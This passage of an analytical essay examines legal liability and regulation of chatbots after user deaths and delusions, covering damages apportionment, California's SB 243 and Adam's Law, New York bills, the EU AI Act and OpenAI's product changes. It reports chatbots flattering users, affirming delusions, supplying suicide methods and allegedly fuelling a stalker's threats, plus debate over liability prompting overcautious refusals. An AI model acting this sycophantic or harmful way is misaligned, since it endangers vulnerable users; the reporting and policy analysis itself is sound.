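Suppose a user dies and his family has $2 million in economic losses and $8 million in non-economic losses. The jury finds the user 30% at fault, a clinic that turned him away 20%, and the chatbot company 50%. The user's 30% is subtracted from the economic losses, which leaves $1.4 million. The family can collect all of that from the company, which can then try to recover the clinic's $400,000 share. The company owes only its own 50% of the non-economic losses, or $4 million. In total it owes the family $5.4 million, before any recovery from the clinic.

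The table shows what the company would owe if the jury divided the fault differently. Punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, would be extra.

| Injured person's fault | Others' fault | Company's fault | Economic loss owed | Non-economic loss owed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 50% | $1.4m | $4.0m | $5.4m |
| 50% | 20% | 30% | $1.0m | $2.4m | $3.4m |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | $1.4m | $2.4m | $3.8m |
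| 0% | 70% | 30% | $2.0m | $2.4m | $4.4m |

The company saves about $2 million if it persuades the jury to move 20 points of fault from itself to the user. It saves less if those points go to the clinic and the clinic can't pay, because the company may then have to cover the clinic's part of the economic loss and might never get the money back. So a company can have a financial reason to blame the person who died slightly more than the people around him.

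The last row resembles Suzanne Adams's case. She did nothing wrong, so the damages would not be reduced, and most of the fault would probably go to her son. If the company's share were 30%, it would still owe her estate the whole economic loss, $1 million more than it would owe with the same share in the death of a user who was half to blame.

Illness doesn't appear in the table because jurors can assign fault only to people and organisations. A company that thinks depression explains 80% of a death can't ask for 80% lower damages for that reason. It has to persuade jurors that the person would have died anyway or was himself at fault.

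Courts can't assign a share of the responsibility to the chatbot either. Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI could not escape liability by arguing that GPT-4o came up with Lines's divine calling by itself. The law still allows OpenAI to argue that his mania would have led to the same result, that the company could not have foreseen the harm, or that other people were at fault.

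The law removes one defense, but it doesn't make companies liable for everything their chatbots write. It also took effect after the deaths of Adam Raine and Suzanne Adams, and California courts generally presume that new laws don't apply to earlier events. The timing may not matter much, because the maker of a defective product has never had to intend an injury to be liable for it.

### Lawsuits by state governments

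State attorneys general can avoid many of these questions by suing over what a company told the public. Florida was the first to sue OpenAI, in June 2026. Florida's complaint has ten counts and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reports that OpenAI moved the case to federal court, where it went to Cannon, and that on 10 July the state asked her to send it back to state court. In October, Bernard and Hendrix described similar claims as heading for nine state courts, a total that seems to include Florida's.

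The eight states that sued in October mainly accuse OpenAI of promising safety that it did not deliver. To win on that claim, a state would generally have to show that the promises were misleading, not that ChatGPT caused a particular person's death, so it would not need to examine anyone's medical history or home life. OpenAI could reply that general statements about caring for safety are not promises, or that it kept its promises for nearly all of its users.

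Such cases can also cost a company far more than one family's lawsuit. In March 2026, the month of the $6 million award in Los Angeles, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had concealed risks to children. Meta now faces a $375 million penalty under the state's consumer protection laws. It settled with a group of state attorneys general in August. Florida has made part of its case harder by also suing for negligence and strict liability. On those counts, it will probably have to prove that ChatGPT caused harm and answer the same arguments about illness and choice that the families face.

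## How each account of blame shapes regulation

A legislature can act without deciding what caused a particular death. For example, it can require every chatbot company to give out a helpline number without finding that any of them did wrong. But legislators must still choose between informing users, helping people in crisis and changing how companies build chatbots, and the three accounts of blame favour different choices.

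If users' choices cause the harm, the natural remedies are warnings, education and parental controls, which leave the product much as it is. If illness causes it, legislators might require a crisis protocol (a set procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thinking), stop chatbots from acting as therapists, or protect specific groups such as people with disabilities. If the product causes it, legislators can restrict particular features, require testing before release and let injured people sue. Some rules fit more than one explanation. For example, a reminder to take a break warns the user, but it also changes a product that otherwise encourages people to keep talking.

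### What the states have enacted

In 2026 Virginia's legislature sent two chatbot bills to its Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) for study. The resulting report, *AI Chatbots* (JCOTS, 2026), counts around 100 chatbot bills nationwide that year and 16 signed into law. The figure of 16 comes from *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026). At least two of the 16 laws date from 2025. New York has two of the 16, so they cover 15 states, not the 16 that JCOTS gives.

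The table sorts these laws by what they require and whom they protect. The count of laws with any special provision for minors comes from JCOTS, and the other counts come from the codes in the tracker.

| Requirement | Whom it protects | Laws |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that the chatbot isn't human | Everyone | 14 |
| Any special provision for minors | Minors | 10 |
| Separate reminders for minors | Minors | 8 |
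| Limits on health advice, or a disclaimer | People seeking health advice | At least 7 |

JCOTS also lists crisis protocols among the provisions that most of the proposals share. Limits on sycophancy are much rarer, and Gluck and Fryc apply their sycophancy code only to Washington's law. They may have missed some, since they don't apply the code to a California bill that restricts flattery.

Legislators have mostly required companies to inform users and respond to crises. They have usually restricted manipulative design only for minors. The protections for adults are roughly what one would expect if harm came from users' choices or mental illness, while teenagers are increasingly protected from the product's design.

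JCOTS wants Virginia to go further and regulate design for adults too. Its proposals would make chatbots flatter less and avoid romantic conversation by default, but adults could turn the flattery and romance on. This would answer part of FIRE's complaint about treating adults like children, because users would still have the choice. JCOTS admits there is little population-level evidence that particular features cause harm. It argues for acting anyway, because governments that waited for conclusive evidence about social media still don't have it.

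### California's SB 243

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) covers chatbots that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts customer-service bots and some game characters and voice assistants. ChatGPT seems to fit the definition, although JCOTS mentions analysts who fear that the exemptions could apply to mainstream companies.

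A company that runs such a chatbot must:

1. Tell users that the chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human.
2. Maintain and publish a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Without a protocol, the company may not let the chatbot talk to anyone.
3. Refer users to a crisis service, such as a hotline, if they express suicidal thoughts.
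4. Tell users it knows to be minors that they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content.
5. Warn everyone that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.
6. Report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year from July 2027.

Anyone whom a violation injures can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

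CalMatters (2025) described the bill as requiring companies to monitor chats for signs of suicidal thinking. The enacted text doesn't expressly require monitoring, but a company can hardly respond to messages that show suicidal thinking unless its software detects them.

SB 243's duty to refer people to a hotline might have changed little for Adam Raine, since ChatGPT repeatedly referred him to crisis resources. Its duty to prevent suicide content is more relevant, because ChatGPT also gave him information about methods. The law has no rule about flattery or memory, which lawyers for Raine's parents and for Michael Lines blame for much of the harm.

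### Adam's Law

Eleven months later Newsom signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) goes much further than SB 243, but only for users under 18. From July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. By default, the chatbot may not send a child notifications or, with some exceptions for older teenagers, use memories of earlier conversations. Conversations are limited by default to an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

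Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from excessively flattering a child, expressing romantic interest, claiming a special understanding of the child or discouraging the child from confiding in an adult. These rules closely match what the Raines allege. The daily limit is about half the time Adam was spending on ChatGPT each day by March 2025.

California's chatbot law gives companies two options when they decide that a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent. They can notify a parent whose account they have linked to the child's, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. They have to tell a parent, where practicable, once they know that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, overstates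 the law by writing that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

Adam's Law draws on all three explanations by combining parental controls, a crisis protocol and limits on design. That is reasonable if illness and design act together to cause harm. Olisaeloka and colleagues think they do, and recommend a similar mixture of testing before release, monitoring afterwards and quick routes to human help.

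The law may not fully protect children who are already ill. It counts severe psychological harm only if it is reasonably foreseeable in "a reasonable child". A company could therefore argue that its risk assessment need not cover the effect of flattery on a child who is becoming psychotic. In injury cases, by contrast, courts hold defendants liable for the full harm they cause, even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. The problem is smaller for suicide, because the law's definition of physical harm doesn't mention a reasonable child.

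SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special rules for minors. Most new California laws take effect on 1 January, and if this deletion does too, the three-hour break reminders will lapse six months before their replacements begin.

### Chatbots as unlicensed professionals

New York's law on companion chatbots took effect on 5 November 2025. Companies must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service, according to New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). They must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that (Counsel Stack, *Notifications*, 2026). Adults get the same protection as children. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

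A more controversial New York bill, S7263, concerns professional advice. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, its sponsor, Gonzalez (2026), presents it as a rule against impersonation that would let users seek damages if a chatbot claimed to be a doctor. According to AGG's *Nationwide Wave Ahead?*, the bill is broader. It would forbid chatbots to give substantive guidance that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it, in fields that include psychology and social work, so a chatbot could break the rule without claiming to have a licence.

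New York's S7263 treats the harm as bad treatment by an unqualified adviser. That description fits a user who wants a diagnosis, but Adam Raine and Stein-Erik Soelberg mostly treated ChatGPT as a confidant. Sympathetic conversation is also hard to separate from psychology. It is easier to apply a ban on impersonation, such as California's AB 489, which forbids companies to imply that a licensed health professional is providing a chatbot's answers (Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*). S7263 went to the New York Senate's Rules Committee on 5 June 2026 (LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025)) and had not passed by early September.

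New York's legislators were more willing to act when children were involved. On the same day in June, they gave final approval to A10379, a bill that would restrict how chatbots talk to minors about mental health, and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul (Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026)).

### Congress, medical devices and the EU

Congress had passed no chatbot law by late August 2026. The House had passed the KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, give minors details of crisis services and suggest a break after three hours. Gluck and Fryc list two Senate bills that committees had approved, the Youth AI Privacy Act and the CHATBOT Act. JCOTS describes a stricter proposal, the GUARD Act, which would ban minors from using AI companions and make companies verify users' ages.

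The KIDS Act package includes the SAFE BOTs Act, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. As introduced, that bill would stop states from regulating the same matters. If Congress enacted that clause, a federal law based mainly on notices and referrals could displace much of Adam's Law, including its limits on flattery.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant, so ChatGPT generally falls outside these rules even if many people use it for therapy. When FDA advisers met in November 2025 to discuss mental-health devices that use generative AI, the agency had authorised none. Adam's Law relies on the same distinction, because it stops companion chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat children unless the FDA regulates the chatbots as devices.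 A company can avoid FDA device regulation by disclaiming any medical purpose, but the disclaimer does not make its product safer for people who confide in it.

The European Union protects named groups more directly. Article 5 of its AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, if this distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025 and covers systems that have this effect unintentionally.

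This rule is based on the user's vulnerability but puts the duty on the company, much as Lines's lawyers do. It could apply to a chatbot that fed the delusions of a man with bipolar disorder. It fits a first breakdown less well, because the Act relies on a definition of disability as a long-term impairment. A healthy adult who becomes delusional after a bereavement might not qualify. A regulator would also have to show that the chatbot exploited the vulnerability, and flattering every user in the same way may not count as exploitation.

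### Testing the illness-based approach

Crisis protocols direct help to the people most likely to die, and some chatbots clearly need them. JCOTS cites a 2025 study that simulated teenagers' health crises with 25 chatbots. General assistants gave specific referrals far more often than companion chatbots (73% compared with 11%). A law that made companion chatbots give referrals as often as general assistants would be a real improvement, even if referrals alone don't save everyone.

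A protocol also doesn't depend on a diagnosis, since the user's own words trigger it. But the California and New York protocols respond only to suicidal thoughts and self-harm. When Michael Lines wrote in March 2025 that he believed he was the son of man, his message would not have triggered either one. A chatbot may have been agreeing with a delusional user for weeks before the user mentions suicide.

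Rules that cover only people with a known illness would miss people whose illness has not been diagnosed. Most of the Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis a chatbot appeared to worsen were in their first psychotic episode, so a company that checked them for an earlier diagnosis of psychosis would probably have found none.

Legislators could instead make companies identify users who are unwell. One of the Virginia bills, SB 796, would have required systems to identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent. It would also have required companies to try to notify emergency services within 24 hours if a user showed signs of a mental health crisis.

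The response to a suicide alert matters because most alerts may be mistaken. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1,500 in every million. Suppose, for illustration, that software detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 1,350 people and wrongly flag 9,985, so about seven in eight alerts would be mistaken. Sending the wrongly flagged people a helpline message would do little harm, but sending emergency services to all of them would do serious harm and discourage people from confiding in chatbots.

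Some safeguards avoid this problem because they don't require a company to guess at anyone's health. Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest that platforms detect very heavy use and encourage those users to take a break or sleep. Someone who has been typing for six hours at night could benefit from that whether he is manic or merely absorbed. A rule against chatbots endorsing delusions would also protect ill people without identifying them.

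### Whether liability makes chatbots less helpful

Law professor Jess Miers, who criticised press coverage of these deaths, and law student Ray Yeh argue in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that laws like California's could leave people in distress worse off. They point out that a company can't prevent every suicide or tell which conversations will end in one. If it risks a lawsuit whenever someone links a conversation to a death, it is safest sending a helpline number or ending the conversation at the first sign of distress.

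Miers and Yeh say that a helpline message makes some users feel ashamed or hopeless, and frustrates those who already know that helplines exist. These users may stop confiding in the chatbot, or go somewhere with less support. The company also has less reason to improve how its chatbot handles conversations about suicide, because every attempt could lead to a lawsuit. Miers and Yeh want legislators to fund better detection of suicide risk and to consider shielding companies from liability, as Section 230 does for online platforms.

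Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* supports the case against greater liability with the history of Section 230. Before Congress passed that law, a court had treated an online service as more responsible for its users' posts because the service moderated them. Companies could therefore have protected themselves by not moderating at all.

The worry about ended conversations is realistic, because the Raines and Lines's lawyers both want ChatGPT to end some conversations automatically. OpenAI had moved away from a similar policy, partly on experts' advice. Adam's Law adds to the pressure by requiring reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. A cautious company might make its chatbot refuse to discuss a teenager's feelings.

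The evidence that chatbots help is weaker than Miers and Yeh's conclusion requires. They cite a study of more than 1,000 users of Replika, 30 of whom said it had helped them avoid suicide. In another study, 13% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for mental health advice, and more than 92% of those said it helped. These reports matter, but surveys leave out people who died, and users may not notice when agreeable advice is making them worse. Neither result shows how people react to a helpline message, and Miers and Yeh give no figures for how often one does harm. An experiment could compare giving people only a helpline number with giving them the number and continuing the conversation, then ask them later whether they had sought help.

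Supporters of liability can also reply that Miers and Yeh overstate what SB 243 does. A person can sue under it only for an injury that results from a violation, so a company that follows the law doesn't become liable under it just because a user later dies. The law also doesn't require companies to end conversations. The argument against liability applies better to ordinary negligence and product claims. SB 243 leaves those claims in place, and their standards are less predictable.

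A reader commenting under Techdirt's article made a blunter case for liability, arguing that shops would stop selling a physical object if it occasionally persuaded people to kill themselves, however useful other customers found it. That comparison underrates the benefits, since regulators allow medicines with grave side effects when they help enough people, though they require companies to test them first. JCOTS says that social media companies' voluntary promises have largely failed to prevent harm, which is a good reason to doubt that companies would take more care if they had less to fear from lawsuits.

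OpenAI's conduct since families began suing it doesn't clearly fit the prediction either. In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, ChatGPT refused to impersonate a divine being for Lines but offered to keep him company. This is only one exchange, but it suggests that a company facing lawsuits can make a chatbot safer without cutting people off.

A narrower liability shield might satisfy some people on both sides. It could protect a company whose chatbot gave helpline details and kept talking sensibly, even if the user later died, but not one whose chatbot supplied a suicide method or told a delusional man that he wasn't delusional. Techdirt says a shield could exist alongside rules against chatbots posing as therapists and limits on humanlike design, so its position may be closer to this compromise than its headline suggests.

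### How far the stories influenced the laws

There is direct evidence that individual deaths influenced California's legislators. They named a law after Adam Raine, and his mother testified in support of it. The Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026), who co-authored the law, publicised the claim that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam had. *SB 1119*, a legislative analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, cites several high-profile incidents in which users harmed themselves. These stories clearly helped put the subject on the agenda and probably influenced the list of forbidden replies.

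It is harder to show that the framing of the deaths determined the kind of law that passed. State senators introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months before Adam died, and Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* reports only that his death brought the bill more attention. Lobbying also shaped the law. An earlier version, summarised in the California Legislature's *SB 243*, required independent audits that the final law omitted. JCOTS says that legislators also added exemptions at the industry's request, and that many advocacy groups then withdrew their support.

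Newsom signed that weaker bill in the same week that he vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes aggressive lobbying by technology groups over both bills. Newsom said he was concerned that AB 1064 could unintentionally ban minors from chatbots altogether. A year later, Adam's Law brought back audits and some of AB 1064's restrictions, this time with OpenAI's support.

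The focus on children also has a legal explanation. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order that discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety. JCOTS reports that several states concentrated on minors for that reason. A law that protects only teenagers therefore isn't good evidence that lawmakers blame adult users for what happens to them.

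Counting similar laws can also be misleading. JCOTS names seven states, including Colorado, Georgia and Washington, that modelled their proposals on California's SB 243. Those proposals may include crisis protocols only because California had already written one, rather than because each legislature separately concluded that illness was the main problem.

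## How each account changes what companies do

Companies sometimes change a chatbot before any law requires it. OpenAI withdrew an unusually flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, more than five months before California enacted SB 243. A company's changes depend partly on what it blames for the harm, and accepting some explanations costs it far more than accepting others.

A company that blames users can tighten its terms and ban people who break them, losing only those customers. If it blames illness, it can build software to detect signs of distress in users and give them more cautious replies, while everyone else keeps the same product. If it blames its own design, it has to retrain the model for everyone, including the many people who liked it as it was.

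A company would find the illness explanation attractive whether or not it is true, because it would justify changing the chatbot for only a few users. Suppose, using invented figures, that a warm, flattering manner accounts for 3% of the time people spend on a chatbot. If the company removed that manner for everyone, it would lose that 3%. If it removed it only for the 1% of users whom software identifies as distressed, it would lose about 0.03%, or somewhat more if those people use the chatbot unusually heavily.

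### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by scoring its replies and adjusting the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users often approve of agreeable answers, so training on their ratings can make a chatbot sycophantic without anyone at the company intending it. OpenAI believes that the new score and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

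*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In a trial, users preferred an updated version of ChatGPT and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the update felt wrong, and three employees said the team had discussed its sycophancy. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. In both accounts, OpenAI released the update despite its testers' doubts because trial users liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

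Users ridiculed the update, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release. The withdrawal fits the design account because it changed the product for everyone. OpenAI also promised to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a launch.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the March version that OpenAI went back to was also too flattering, but the company chose it because an older one would have been worse at maths, science and coding. Jacob Irwin's harmful conversations about faster-than-light travel took place in May, after the withdrawal.

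### Different rules for fragile users and teenagers

On 4 August 2025, three weeks before the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o had sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It also introduced reminders to take a break and promised tools for detecting distress. The reminders are a small design change for anyone who has long conversations, while the detection tools fit the illness account. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month, was a much larger design change.

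Altman's public explanation leaned towards mental illness. He wrote that most users can tell reality from fiction or role-play but "a small percentage cannot", in a post quoted in TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT*. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were typical, that would be 40 to 120 million people. Most of them will never become psychotic, but a safeguard for a group that large would come close to changing the product for everyone.

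In September OpenAI began testing a system that moves sensitive conversations to a more careful model, regardless of which model the user has chosen. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch is temporary and applies message by message. This is close to a pure illness approach, although the system responds to what someone writes, not to a diagnosis. Turley was answering GPT-4o users who had reacted strongly to the change, some of whom presumably saw it as overriding their choice.

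OpenAI planned stricter rules for teenagers than for adults. Its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced controls that would let parents link their account to a teenager's, turn off ChatGPT's memory and receive an alert if the system detected acute distress. Altman added that software would estimate each user's age, and that people whose age was in doubt would get the version for under-18s. Some adults might have to show identification. The teenagers' version would refuse to discuss suicide even for creative writing, the purpose Adam Raine had given for his requests. Adults could still discuss suicide for that purpose, so OpenAI accepted much of the design account for teenagers but kept the argument from choice for adults.

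These safeguards may not work as well as OpenAI hoped. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) described a critical report on the alerts. The same month, Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested ChatGPT for Teens and rated it an unacceptable risk, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026).

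Altman returned to the argument for adult freedom in a post on 14 October 2025, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). He said that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now relax its restrictions in most cases. When critics objected to his plan to allow erotica, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune (2025)). He also said the company would treat users in a mental health crisis very differently from everyone else, Storyboard18 reported. He combined two accounts, treating most adults as free to choose and a minority as ill and in need of protection.

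The evidence OpenAI published two weeks later only partly supports Altman's claim about mitigation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians compared replies from GPT-5 and GPT-4o in deliberately difficult conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance. GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies, so roughly half to three fifths of the problem remained in these cases. OpenAI had achieved this by retraining the default model for everyone, including teaching it not to affirm delusions, so the company was also fixing the design even though Altman had spoken of a fragile minority.

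### The protests over GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o without warning, and users protested. One Reddit post was titled "4o saved my life. And now it's being shut down". OpenAI soon restored the model for paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on for their work "was a mistake", according to Mint's *Sam Altman warns some ChatGPT users are using AI in ‘self-destructive ways’* (2025).

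TechRadar treated the protesters as the small percentage of users who Altman said can't tell reality from fiction. That is unfair, because someone can miss a chatbot's manner, or need it for creative work, without being deluded about what the chatbot is. But OpenAI learned from the protests that a safer design could drive customers away.

Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October and told staff that the safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. This is good evidence that OpenAI's managers believed the safety changes had reduced engagement, but weaker evidence that the safety changes really did, since Turley also blamed unusually strong competition. OpenAI then let users choose a friendlier personality, which may satisfy many of them without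 bringing back the flattery.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and users protested again, partly because they found its replacement cold. OpenAI (2026) said it retired the model because newer ones now offered the warmth people had asked for, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated this at about 100,000 people. The percentage understates demand because users who didn't pay had been unable to choose GPT-4o since August.

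Retiring GPT-4o removed the model that the Raines and Michael Lines blame, but it is poor evidence that OpenAI accepted their account. The company did not give safety as a reason, though a company facing lawsuits over a model has an obvious motive not to call it dangerous. OpenAI also kept GPT-4o available to outside developers at the time, and let business and education customers use it in customised chatbots until 3 April. That would be odd if the company had withdrawn the model mainly because it considered the design unsafe.

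### Character.AI and Anthropic

Character.AI, the service Sewell Setzer used, went further than OpenAI in restricting teenagers. It announced in October 2025 that from 25 November nobody under 18 could hold open-ended conversations with its characters, and it limited teenagers to two hours a day until then. The company cited news reports and regulators' questions, and several families were already suing it. The ban implies that the product's central feature is unsuitable for children, but adults can still use it. It also takes away something many teenagers valued, and some will move to services with fewer safeguards.

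Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, requires users of its app to be at least 18. In December 2025 it described software that looks for signs of suicide risk in conversations and shows helpline details. It also reported testing its models for sycophancy and for how they respond to delusions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy by 2022, about three years before OpenAI added one to its launch process. Companies can evidently work on sycophancy before anyone sues over it. Anthropic may also have had less to lose from doing so, since it relies more on business customers, who have little use for a chatbot that acts as a friend.

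### What detection costs

Detecting distress produces false alarms, which OpenAI accepts in order to find more of the people in danger. Even a switch to a more careful model may annoy a novelist whose fiction is mistaken for real distress.

Detection also requires software to examine and sometimes store what people confide. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In its tests of risk that emerged over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained errors. They are useful because a request that looks harmless on its own may look different alongside earlier messages. But they also mean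 that a company keeps notes on users' crises, and users may not know what those notes contain.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an opt-in feature that lets adults name a friend or relative whom OpenAI may notify if its software and trained reviewers detect a serious concern. This respects users' choices more than an alert they never agreed to, but they have to set it up first. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that setting it up may be difficult for a person in crisis.

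Futurism points out that some people confide in ChatGPT because they don't want another person to know. Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide at 29, had told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). An alert might have saved her, but if she had expected one, she might have told the chatbot nothing. A company that announces alerts and then sees fewer worrying messages can't easily tell whether fewer users are in danger or more of them are hiding it.

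OpenAI told the Canadian government that the Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages had not met its threshold for a referral to the police. The company has also said that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by Edelson, the Raines' law firm. After the shooting, OpenAI lowered its threshold, so a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company makes a referral. The change is voluntary, and OpenAI can reverse it at any time (The Next Web, 2026).

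OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown. Without one, nobody outside the company can tell how many referrals concerned a real threat or how many sent police to someone who was ill and harmless.

Techdirt blames such monitoring on demands that companies be held liable. That concern about liability is reasonable, because a company that fears blame for missing a threat has good reason to report more people. Techdirt also calls OpenAI's policy on police referrals a response to the Raines' lawsuit. OpenAI published the policy on the day the Raines sued, but its staff had reviewed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account and considered a referral two months earlier, so the lawsuit can't have created the practice.

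### A ban that protected someone else

In a California case from April 2026, a woman asked a court to keep a user banned for her own protection, though banning a user can look like a way for a company to get rid of a problem without solving it. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports her allegations that GPT-4o fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her, encouraged him to send her death threats, and produced false clinical reports portraying her as dangerous, which he sent to her family and colleagues.

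Police arrested the man in January on charges that included communicating bomb threats. A court found him unfit to stand trial, and he later left a mental health facility because of what the lawsuit calls a procedural failure by the state. OpenAI suspended his account on 8 April, when it says it first learned of the situation, and the woman sued the next day. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the account blocked until a hearing on 6 May and to give her lawyers the man's chat logs. The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused any of the harm.

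All three explanations could apply to this man. He allegedly harassed someone, he was seriously ill, and the product allegedly made him worse. The judge could use a ban to protect the woman without choosing among them, but the ban didn't treat the man's illness or stop him from using another company's chatbot. A ban is harder to justify when a user endangers only himself, because it protects nobody else and may remove a source of support.

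The woman also alleges that OpenAI's software deactivated the account in August 2025 over "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that a safety team member restored it the next day, although the chats named people he was targeting. If so, a human reviewer mistook a real warning for a false alarm. She says she had also sent OpenAI a notice of abuse, which is hard to reconcile with the company's statement about when it first learned of the danger.

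### What prompted the changes

Lawsuits, press coverage and internal warnings often came close together, so the order of events can rule out some explanations but rarely proves one.

| Change at OpenAI | Earlier signs inside the company | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of the GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers' doubts | Users' ridicule |
| Break reminders, August 2025 | A study of heavy users | Reports of delusions |
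| Parental controls, September 2025 | Work that OpenAI says had already begun | The Raines' lawsuit |
| Lower threshold for police referrals, by April 2026 | Staff discussion of the shooter's account | The Tumbler Ridge shooting |

The break reminders are the most informative case, because employees described the reasons as well as the dates. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The safety researchers thought of encouraging people to take breaks, but some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the idea went no further until months later, after reports of how severely some users had suffered. Those reports probably added urgency to an idea that came from internal research.

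As early as 2020, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, found that the company's technology sometimes gave disturbing, detailed answers about eating disorders and suicide. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Five years later, internal warnings alone had not been enough to get OpenAI's investigators to search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

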